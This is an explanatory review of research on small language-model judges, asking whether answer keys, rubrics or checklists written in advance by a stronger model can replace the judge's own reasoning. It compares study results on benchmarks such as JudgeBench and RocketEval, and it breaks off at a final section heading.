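# Can guidance written in advance by a stronger model replace reasoning in a weaker AI judge?

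## The question and how it can be tested

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score a response or to choose the better of two. A response can be a chatbot's answer, a summary, a research report or a proof. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Developers now use judges to compare models, grade examination answers and supply the reward when training new models.

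A pointwise judge sees one response and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. A pairwise judge sees two responses to the same task and picks one. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise scoring avoids that growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that scores may shift when the judge model changes. The order of the responses also affects pairwise verdicts. When the researchers swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute mark, such as partial credit on a student's solution, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026).

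Many users would like the judge to be small. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, write the cost of judging N responses as

C = N × (α·B_in + β·B)

where B_in is the length of the prompt, B is the length of the judge's output, and α and β are the prices per token (a word or piece of a word). A small model lowers both prices, and a judge that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning lowers B as well. How much this matters depends on N. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected 129,770 short verdicts from five judges, large and small, for $237, so a one-off evaluation need not be expensive. A training run that scores every attempt at every task is another matter, and so is a judge that must approve each step of a running process, as in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026).

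Hosted models have drawbacks besides cost. Laddha and colleagues point out that a company can change a hosted model without telling its users, that hosting adds delay, and that the data leaves the user's network. The judge in *aipsy-judge* (2026), which assesses the psychological safety of chatbot conversations, runs on a single Mac with 48 GB of memory, and no transcript leaves the machine.

Small models judge less well than large ones when the judgement takes reasoning. One remedy is for a strong model to write guidance before anyone has seen the response, which the weak judge then reads in its prompt every time. Strong and weak here mean the more and less capable of the models in a given experiment. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, built a system this way. A frontier model read the papers of Taiwanese national examinations once and extracted each question with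 its scoring standard, and cheaper models did all the grading. The guidance lengthens the prompt for every response, but the user pays for the strong model's output only once, so the saving depends on having many responses to the same task. If there is only one response, the strong model might as well judge it directly.

### The four parts of a judgement

A car drives out at 40 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? A response gives 50 km/h because 50 is halfway between 40 and 60. The correct answer is 48 km/h. If the road is 120 km long, the car takes three hours out and two hours back, so it covers 240 km in five hours. The result is the same for any length of road. The average is below the midpoint because the car spends longer at the lower speed.

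A judge has several things to do before it can reject this response, and advance guidance can do only some of them on its behalf. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a useful way to see which. They trained a pairwise judge, EvalPlanner, to write an evaluation plan, then carry the plan out, then state a verdict. In symbols, with x for the task, a and b for the two responses, z for the plan, e for its execution and y for the verdict:

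p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e p(y | e, z, x, a, b) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(z | x)

The factor for the plan, p(z | x), contains neither a nor b, so the plan depends only on the task and a different, stronger model could write it beforehand. EvalPlanner uses a single model for everything, and its plans mix criteria to check with a reference answer to check against. Separating these two gives a judgement four parts.

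| Part of the judgement | In the average-speed problem | What advance guidance can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to check | Seeing that the method matters as well as the sums | All of it, if the writer foresees the errors that matter |
| Knowing the right answer | Working out 48 km/h | All of it, where the task has a right answer |
| Applying both to this response | Finding the claim of 50 km/h and recognising that it is wrong | Instructions on how to look, but not the looking |
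| Combining the findings into a verdict | Deciding what correct sums with a wrong method are worth | A rule, such as points per item |

Nobody can write in advance how the guidance applies to a particular response. A strong model could assess each response for the weak judge, but that would require a strong-model call per response, which would eliminate the saving from using a weak judge.

The rule for combining a judge's answers into a verdict can matter more than everything else. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), judges graded security reports against checklists of yes-or-no questions. With one checklist written by a model, a report passed only if every answer was yes, and 5.6% of the correct reports passed. Allowing a single no raised the figure to 69.4%, with the judge's answers unchanged. A few lines of ordinary code can apply a rule like this, so the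 weak model doesn't have to do the last step of the judgement.

Without a fixed rule, a judge can go wrong at the final step, when it chooses a verdict. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the rubric (a set of criteria for judging responses to a task) required a complete, directly usable replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement but preferred it anyway for its better explanation. This is an execution error, meaning a wrong verdict reached from correct guidance.

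The plan can also introduce errors. In an example from Saha and colleagues, the task is to extract a restaurant's name and type from a sentence about a French pub. EvalPlanner's plan gives the type as "French pub", and the judge marks down both responses for writing "pub", which looks like a good answer. Both lose the same credit, so the pairwise verdict is unaffected, but a pointwise judge with the same plan would have failed a good response.

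### Three degrees of guidance

Suppose a strong model may write one line for the weak judge of the average-speed response.

The instruction *"Check the arithmetic"* points to the wrong thing to check, so it leaves nearly all of the reasoning to the judge. The arithmetic is correct, since 40 plus 60 is 100 and half of that is 50. A judge that follows the instruction literally will pass the response. To reject it, the judge must notice without help that the response averaged the wrong things, and must know or work out the correct method.

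The guidance "Average speed is total distance over total time" gives the judge the principle. The judge still has to notice that the problem gives no distance, pick one or call it d, work out two travel times, and simplify 2d / (d/40 + d/60) to 48. Alternatively, it could notice that the response never computes a time and conclude that its method cannot be right in general. Either way, the judge must make an inference about this response that the guidance does not contain.

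Guidance can simply give the judge the correct answer, such as "The answer is 48." The judge then finds the final figure in the response, for example 50, and compares it with 48. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Graders should cheat* that a grader with the solution no longer needs to solve the problem. The remaining work is mostly reading, such as recognising that 13.3 metres per second is the same speed as 48 kilometres per hour. Lin found that nearly all of the benefit of an examination rubric came from the official answer.

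Each step down this list leaves the judge less reasoning to do, but also makes the text apply to fewer problems. The instruction about arithmetic applies to any calculation, the formula to any problem about average speed, and the number to only one problem. An answer key also doesn't help the judge assess a response that reaches 48 by luck, or one that sets up the right equation and makes a mistake at the end. If the key is wrong, the judge has no working that could reveal the error.

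A reference answer can help a judge even when it could solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the responses it was judging misled it. They tested ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the responses swapped. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgements with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when it was given a reference answer.

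The guidance could take forms other than a single line. Zhou and colleagues list worked solutions, task-specific rating guidelines, earlier human ratings, saved search results and, for questions about pictures, written descriptions of the image. Not all of these come from a stronger model, which affects how their results bear on the question here.

### The share of the gap closed

One number summarises how far guidance carries a weak judge towards a strong one:

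share of the gap closed = (guided weak score − unguided weak score) / (strong score − unguided weak score)

Suppose the weak judge gives the correct verdict on 60% of responses alone and 75% with guidance, while the strong judge is correct on 80%. The guidance has closed (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or three quarters, of the gap between the two judges. A score of zero means the guidance did not improve the weak judge's accuracy, and a score of one means the weak judge matches the strong one. This measure adapts the "performance gap recovered" from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which used it for the opposite arrangement, where strong models learn from a weak model's labels.

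The share of the gap closed has no sensible meaning where the weak model already beats the strong one, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes. It is also unstable when the gap is small. If the gap is two points, a one-point fluctuation moves the share by 50 percentage points. The result also depends on which of the strong model's scores is used. Zhou and colleagues tested two Google models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences. The smaller, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 82.1% alone and 88.0% with guidance. The larger, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 88.1% alone and 94.4% with guidance. Guidance therefore closed 98% of the gap between Flash and the unguided Pro, but only 48% of the gap between Flash and the guided Pro. Neither figure isolates the effect of guidance that a strong model writes unaided, because the researchers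 wrote some of the guidelines by hand and had Pro distil the others from responses that already carried ratings.

A worse problem arises when the score measures agreement with the strong judge. The strong judge then scores 100% by definition, even though in the invented case above it is wrong about 20 of every 100 responses. A weak judge that copied all its verdicts, including the mistakes, would appear to have closed the whole gap. If the strong model believed that the average speed was 50 km/h and said so in its guidance, both judges would pass the faulty response, and the experiment would record a success. A weak judge that ignored the guidance and correctly failed the response would lose marks.

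Shared mistakes of this kind are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models that shared its errors scored too high and stronger models scored too low, because correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. Rubric grading shows some signs of the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), all five judges gave the top mark for coherence to the same five responses, which the benchmark's labels placed one level lower.

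A sound test scores every judge against something outside the models being compared: a proved answer, an error that the experimenter planted, or expert labels. Expert labels can mislead, however. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that AI judges often appear to match or surpass humans when human raters disagree and researchers pool their ratings into one label.

### Accuracy and agreement

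Studies of judges report their results in several statistics, which are not interchangeable.

- **Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the correct label. It can flatter a useless judge when most of the test items are bad. The checklist that passed 5.6% of correct security reports also caught 98.6% of flawed ones, and Asgari and colleagues calculate that its accuracy would be 89% on a set with nine flawed reports in ten, but 52% on a balanced set.
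- **Krippendorff's alpha** measures how far a group of raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. It handles more than two raters, which is why *Tiny Moves* (2026) chose it.
- **Intraclass correlation** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses and not from differences between judges. It falls when the responses earn similar marks, even if the judges disagree no more than usual.
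- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's or Kendall's) measures whether two raters put responses in the same order. A judge that gives everyone ten points too many can still have a perfect rank correlation with the experts.

Alpha and intraclass correlation usually measure agreement among judges. Judges can agree and all be wrong, so showing that guidance makes weak judges agree more is much weaker evidence than showing that it makes them more accurate. Han and Kim had a strong model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but their rank correlation with expert ratings did not detectably change. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as closely as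 humans did, but their agreement with humans was only 58% and 66% of the level among humans. On the one criterion with a verifiable answer, their agreement with humans was 88% of that level.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

Testing a weak judge only with and without a strong model's guidance does not show why its score changed. The judge might have benefited from the strong model's knowledge, or only from a reminder to work item by item. Six experimental conditions are used to distinguish these explanations.

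| Judge | Guidance | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | The starting point |
| Weak | Written by the weak judge | Shows the effect of planning without outside knowledge |
| Weak | Written by the strong model | Against the row above: what the strong model's knowledge adds |
| Weak | Written by experts | Against the row above: what flaws in the strong model's text cost |
| Strong | None | The level the weak judge has to reach |
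| Strong | The same text as the weak judge | Against the weak judge: what is lost in applying the guidance |

Whoever writes the guidance must not see the responses or the labels, or the guidance may give the verdict away. Zhang and colleagues' annotators drafted their criteria from the instruction alone. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) followed the same rule for the condition in which a judge writes its own rubric, and first removed the benchmark's existing rubrics from each example. Han and Kim add a control that few studies have. They applied the same kind of rewriting to randomly chosen clauses, to test whether it mattered which clauses the strong model improved. The choice of clauses mattered for agreement among the judges, but agreement with humans was, if anything, slightly higher after the random edits.

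Existing experiments seldom include all six conditions. Zhang and colleagues come close, testing seven judges on 1,147 response pairs with no rubric, the judge's own rubric and an expert rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, chose the better response in 40.2% of pairs with no rubric, 46.7% with its own and 73.4% with the expert one. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 57.3%, 60.4% and 82.5%. Guessing would score 50%, but the researchers had favoured pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. With the expert rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 16 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro with no rubric, but 9 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro with the expert rubric. Good guidance can evidently improve accuracy more than switching to a stronger judge. However, experts wrote that guidance, and no weak judge in this comparison received a rubric from a stronger model.

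## When judging an answer takes reasoning

Some models can work with or without extended written reasoning, as the user chooses. Comparing the two modes shows how much a judge gains from reasoning, because everything else about the model stays the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran this comparison on RewardBench with three small Qwen3 models, which have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). They also gave the non-reasoning judges two kinds of advance guidance. One was a rubric for each subset of the benchmark. The other was a reference answer to each task, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. The 4-billion-parameter (4B) judge chose the better response in these percentages of cases:

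| 4B judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, no guidance | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Non-reasoning, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.24–1.34 |
| Non-reasoning, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.24–1.55 |
| Reasoning, no guidance | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.47–2.45 |

There was almost nothing to gain on ordinary chat, but reasoning added 19 points on mathematics and code. If the share of the gap closed is calculated with the reasoning judge's score in place of the strong model's, Sonnet's reference answers closed 45% of the gap on mathematics and code, and the rubrics closed 8%. On hard chat, where the differences between responses are subtle, the answers closed 55% and the rubrics 47%. The comparison is a little unfair to rubrics, because each rubric covered a whole subset of the benchmark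 while each reference answer addressed one task.

On safety, however, the rubric judge beat the reasoning judge by almost eight points. Its rubrics specified what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusing harmless requests. Much of this is policy, and a judge without access to the policy can't deduce it by reasoning for longer.

On mathematics and code, the 1.7B judge gained 21 points from reasoning and about nine from the reference answers. The 0.6B judge gained 19 points there from reasoning but nothing from the reference answers, so having the answer in the prompt is evidently not enough for a very small model.

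### Where reasoning helps and where it hurts

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judging with and without reasoning in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. These figures may understate the value of reasoning, because the "non-reasoning" judge still wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, and small or sometimes negative in safety and factual knowledge.

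The researchers describe three patterns, with a case for each.

Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify steps. In one problem, the judge had to check how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the response with the fuller explanation, although that response had miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. With reasoning on, the judge computed ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the other response.

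Reasoning adds little when the better response is obvious. For example, when one response attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, both judges chose the iron oxide response.

Reasoning can also hurt by bringing in irrelevant points. In one example, a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the non-reasoning judge picked the correct response. The reasoning judge considered whether the test should use the dominant arm and why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one, then picked the wrong option.

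This last case is weaker evidence than it looks. The non-reasoning judge favoured the correct response partly for its greater detail, and the same preference had misled it in the mathematics problem. The reasoning judge erred because it lacked the correct answer, and an answer key would have prevented the mistake.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train 3B and 7B judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring two responses. The judges were rewarded mostly for ranking the responses in the right order. On a test with human labels, the 7B judge reached an F1 score of 75.1 (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds). The same base model scored 68.0 after ordinary fine-tuning on example judgements, and 59.8 before any judge training.

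Chen and colleagues then sorted the test questions into five domains and estimated what share in each needed reasoning to judge. For every ten-point rise in that share, the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning fell by about four points, and the further benefit of reinforcement learning rose by about two. These slopes are rough because they are based on only five domains. Longer reasoning was not better in itself, since F1 fell to 71.3 when the researchers added a reward for length.

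### JudgeBench

Much of this research relies on *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they can't rely on style. Its hard questions, all with known answers, come from college-level examinations, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired a right response with a wrong one. The two responses look much alike because the same model wrote both.

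The judge sees each of the 350 pairs in both orders. It gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%, and one that guessed once per pair and chose the same response in both orders would score 50%.

GPT-4o scored 56.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has three settings for how much it reasons, scored 70.6% at the lowest, 76.6% at the middle and 80.9% at the highest. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised its score from 69.4% to 89.8% on the logic puzzles and from 83.3% to 100% on code, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. Judges, like people, seem seldom able to reason their way to a fact they never learned.

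Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, as expected, because the method selects questions that are difficult for the model that wrote the responses. Together, the two sets contain 620 pairs, the size now listed for the benchmark in the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026).

JudgeBench scores have since risen a good deal. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two scores for each judge: 93.5% and 80.5% for Kimi-K3, 90.9% and 87.0% for the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, and only 56.5% and 59.7% for Qwen3.5-2B. The benchmark is therefore now fairly easy for the best judges, but it still separates small models well.

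In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a 4B model with reasoning scored 84.0% as a judge, about level with the far larger GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Kev-4B, a model of the same size that gives verdicts without reasoning, scored 15.7 points lower even with a checklist. An ordinary 4B model with its reasoning switched off did no better than Kev-4B, and 43.1% of its verdicts changed when the two responses swapped places. To replace reasoning in a 4B judge, guidance would have to close a gap of roughly 16 points on this test.

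### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

If a judge has to solve a problem to judge a response to it, its accuracy should depend on whether it can solve the problem. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions as well as judge responses to them. Overall, the two scores were close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. The gap was larger in some subjects. GPT-4o judged mathematics better than it solved it (75.0% against 58.9%), and all four models were worse at judging code than at writing it. These averages do not show whether a model misjudges the same questions it fails to answer.

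Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, compared how well models judge answers to questions they can and cannot answer themselves. Eleven models answered questions from 21 tasks, then judged whether weaker models had answered the same questions correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score as a judge of 88.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest. That difference exaggerates the effect of knowing the answer, because questions that a judge can answer are often easy. Weaker models tend to get them right too, so a judge that accepts nearly every answer will do well on them. All eleven judges called more responses correct than actually were, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

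Looking only at wrong responses removes this distortion. Llama 3.1 405B rejected 60% of them when it had answered the question correctly itself, and 31% when it had not. All eleven judges rejected a larger share when they had answered correctly, with rates of 46% to 75%, compared with 30% to 51% when they had not. Even on questions they had answered correctly, they all accepted at least a quarter of the wrong responses, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 could be misled by solutions to problems it was able to solve.

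Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is "largely independent" of answering ability. They base this on partial correlations, which measure how closely the two abilities go together once the correctness of the response is held fixed. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and never above 0.5. However, the rejection rates suggest a closer link, since Llama caught roughly twice the share of errors when it could answer the question as when it couldn't.

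The researchers then put each judge's own earlier answer into its prompt as a reference. The correlations rose by 0.35 on average, but this is nearly automatic, because a judge that compares responses with its own answer will tend to be right when that answer is right. Judging accuracy is the better test, and on MMLU-Pro it improved only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions. Weaker models' own answers are more often wrong, which is a reason to take the reference from a stronger model.

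### Reasoning only where it pays

Written guidance has a competitor. Instead of helping a judge that never reasons, a developer can let it reason on the cases that need it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes a method for this called RACER, in which a small neural network, the router, decides for each case whether to switch reasoning on. The router tries to

maximise E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

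where E is the average over cases, z is the task with its two responses, and a is the choice to reason or not. The reward r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost relative to a non-reasoning verdict, and C is the budget. A budget of 2 thus allows twice the tokens of a judge that never reasons.

To train the router, Zhang and colleagues had a judge decide 40,000 pairs in both modes and recorded the tokens used and whether each verdict was correct. During training, a penalty on token use rises when the router is over budget and falls when it is under. Cases in actual use may differ from the training cases, so the method also gives more weight to examples on which the router does badly. Each example's weight is proportional to exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ), where rᵢ is the example's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and a smaller τ makes the emphasis stronger.

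In a test with two 8B models built on Llama 3.1, the non-reasoning judge was right 67.3% of the time. Reasoning on every case raised accuracy to 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. RACER, which selects the cases that get reasoning, reached 80.4% at about 2.5 times the cost. Selecting cases at random gave 75.0% at 2.9 times the cost. Selective reasoning can match or beat constant reasoning because long reasoning makes the judge get some cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right. A simpler approach, asking the judge whether it needs to reason, failed to separate the cases because the Qwen3 judges answered yes more than 99% of the time.

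Whether routing or guidance uses fewer resources depends on what is measured. Jayarao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, including those for reading the prompt, and found that the 4B judge used at most 2.45 times as many with reasoning as for a direct verdict. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens and got a ratio of 6.25 for a model of the same size. The difference in time can be far larger. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports a median of 117 seconds per verdict for its reasoning judge on a laptop, against 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B. By comparison, guidance that makes the prompt a third longer adds little to the wait.

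The two methods also suit different work. A router must first be trained on thousands of labelled comparisons, while guidance needs no training. Once trained, the router can save money even on a task with only one pair of responses.

### A prediction about guidance

Reasoning helps judges most in mathematics and code, where they may have to solve the problem before they can tell whether an answer is correct. If that is why reasoning helps, **guidance should help most where it removes the need to solve the problem**. An answer key should therefore replace much of a judge's reasoning on such tasks, while a list of things to check should replace little of it because the judge would still have to find the answer.

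The results from Jayarao and colleagues are consistent with this. On mathematics and code, reference answers closed far more of the gap than rubrics did. The contrast was sharper on JudgeBench, where Kev-4B scored 15.7 points below the reasoning judge with the checklist but 4.0 points above it with a reference answer. The 4.0-point lead is small enough to be due to chance.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested the prediction on models that already reason by giving them the answer. Ten models judged responses to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, with the verified answer in the prompt. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and lowering their reasoning effort made no detectable difference. This is suggestive but not decisive, because the models still did some reasoning at low effort, there was no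 condition without the answer, and most of the "correct" labels came from agreement among the judges themselves.

Safety is an exception to the prediction as stated, because the rubric there supplied a policy rather than a solution. Proofs are a harder case because they have no final answer to compare with an answer key, so even a judge that has a correct solution must follow an argument that may differ from it.

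## Checklists written in advance for small judges

In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) had a strong model, GPT-4o, write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task and a small model apply it to every response. They tested 13 small models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, as judges. If guidance helps mainly by sparing the judge from solving the problem, a checklist should help less than an answer key unless its questions contain the answers, as some of RocketEval's do.

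### Where small judges fail

The researchers first looked for where small judges go wrong. They had each judge score responses to the 1,024 real user requests in WildBench from 1 to 10. They then converted the scores into pairwise verdicts (first better, second better or tie), so a judge that guessed would agree with another about a third of the time.

Each judge scored responses in three ways: directly, after writing its own analysis of the response, and after reading GPT-4o's analysis. The table gives the percentage of verdicts on which the judge agreed with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

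| Judge | With GPT-4o, own analysis | With GPT-4o, GPT-4o's analysis | With Claude, own analysis | With Claude, GPT-4o's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 36.4 | 70.3 | 36.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 45.0 | 76.6 | 45.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 74.0 | 49.2 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.4 | 74.0 | 62.3 | 62.9 |

Agreement with GPT-4o overstates how well the small judges perform when they are given GPT-4o's analysis, because the analysis largely reveals GPT-4o's verdict. Agreement with Claude is a fairer measure. GPT-4o agreed with Claude 60.7% of the time, and its analysis closed about nine tenths of the gap between the 1.5B judge's unaided agreement with Claude and that figure. Writing its own analysis did not help the 1.5B judge, which agreed with Claude slightly more often (40.6%) when it scored directly.

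In this experiment, GPT-4o read each response and listed its strengths and weaknesses, so its help was not guidance written in advance. The small judge only had to turn the list into a number. The experiment shows that small judges can manage the last step of a judgement, combining findings into a verdict, but they fail at producing the findings.

The small judges also had some guidance written in advance. WildBench supplies a checklist for every task, drafted by strong models and revised by people, and the judging prompt included it. Even with the checklist, Qwen2-1.5B scored 36.4%, barely above chance. There was no condition without the checklist, so its effect is unknown, but giving a very small model a list of questions and asking for a score was evidently not enough to make it judge well.

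To see why, the researchers asked the judges each checklist question separately and more than once. A language model picks its words at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so its answers can change from run to run. Over three runs, Qwen2-1.5B contradicted itself on more than half of the questions, compared with the 75% expected from coin tosses.

Earlier answers also affected later ones. The researchers filled in all the previous answers as "yes", then all as "no", and compared the judge's answers to the next question. The more answers they filled in, the more often the judge's next answer differed between the two cases, and small models were generally affected the most. An early mistake in a small judge's long analysis may therefore lead to errors later in it.

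### Turning answers into a score

RocketEval is designed to avoid both problems. GPT-4o reads the task and a reference response, then writes five to ten questions. The small judge answers each question separately, seeing the task and the response being judged but not its answers to the other questions. The prompts start with the same text, so the software can reuse most of the computation from one question to the next.

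The method also ignores the word that the judge would have written. It reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for question i and computes

p̂ᵢ = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The score of a response is the average over the N questions:

s = (p̂₁ + p̂₂ + … + p̂_N) / N

Suppose the judge answers the same question about two responses, giving "Yes" a probability of 0.55 for the first and 0.90 for the second, with the remainder on "No". "Yes" is the more likely answer both times, so the responses tie if only the answers are counted, but the second scores higher if the probabilities are used.

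If some responses to the task already carry marks from people or a strong model, the method can learn which questions matter. It fits a predictor f, made of many decision trees, from the p̂ values to the marks, and mixes the prediction with the plain average:

s′ = (1 − α)·s + α·f(p̂₁, …, p̂_N)

α = 1 − KL(P_r ‖ P_ideal) / ε

Here P_r is the distribution of the existing marks, P_ideal is an even spread over the scale, KL measures how far the two distributions differ, and ε is the largest value KL can take. α is close to 1 when the marks are well spread, so the predictor largely determines the score, and close to 0 when every response earned the same mark, since there is then little to learn from. This version needs marked responses for every task, so it relies on more than guidance written in advance. The results below use the plain average unless labels are mentioned.

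### Agreement with human verdicts

The main test compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. GPT-4o, used as an ordinary judge, agreed with the human verdicts 66.6% of the time, and humans agreed with one another 64.7% of the time. The table shows how often, in percent, seven of the small judges agreed with the human verdicts.

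| Judge | Own analysis | Six fixed questions | GPT-4o's checklist | GPT-4o's checklist, plain yes/no | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 57.8 | 53.1 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6 | 46.9 | 63.8 | 57.5 | 75% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.7 | 42.1 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 33% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9 | 43.9 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 70% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.4 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 31.2 | 71% |
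| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 23.4 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.9 | 40.8 | 54.3 | 33.4 | 71% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between a judge's score with its own analysis and GPT-4o's 66.6% was closed by using GPT-4o's checklist instead. Llama-3-8B closed three quarters of the gap and came within a point of the rate at which humans agree with each other. Llama-3.2-1B gained almost nothing, but size alone can't explain this, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is half as large and gained 29 points.

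The judges in the "own analysis" column were given a reference answer in their prompt, following MT-Bench's usual practice. The shares therefore measure how much better RocketEval is than giving a small judge a reference answer and asking for a score, and they may understate how much guidance adds for a judge with no help.

Much of the gain came from reading the probabilities. With plain yes-or-no answers, Qwen2-1.5B fell to 31.2%, about where it had started, and Llama-3-8B's gain shrank from eight points to two. All 13 judges did worse without the probabilities, and four of them, including Qwen2-7B, did worse than with their own analysis. Ties are one likely reason. A count of "yes" answers to seven questions can take only eight values, so many pairs tie, while averages of probabilities seldom do.

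RocketEval therefore combines at least two changes: GPT-4o's knowledge of the task and a better way of getting a judgment from a small model. RocketEval did not test checklists that the small judges wrote themselves, which would have helped separate the effects of these changes.

### A test with less to gain

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller benefits. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six styles. The judges were GPT-4o itself and seven models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each judge answered the checklist questions and then chose its own final verdict.

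On 885 pairs of responses, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, but checklists improved the small judges only slightly. On 250 responses that experts had marked from 1 to 5, checklists raised some judges' agreement with the experts and made little difference to others. The experts' marks correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, which limits how closely any judge could agree with them.

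Two differences from RocketEval probably explain much of the contrast. Furuhashi and colleagues used judges with at least 7 billion parameters, and even in RocketEval, Qwen2-7B gained only four points. They also ran every judge ten times, with and without checklists, and took the majority verdict or the average mark. Combining repeated runs removes much of the randomness Wei and colleagues found in small judges, which left less for the checklist to correct.

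The ten runs also showed when a judge was unsure. Using the checklist only where the unguided verdicts were split improved judgments of the pairs by a statistically significant amount in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist style, but no combination improved significantly on the 1-to-5 marks. Two of the small judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, never improved significantly with this method.

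### Ranking models and judging responses

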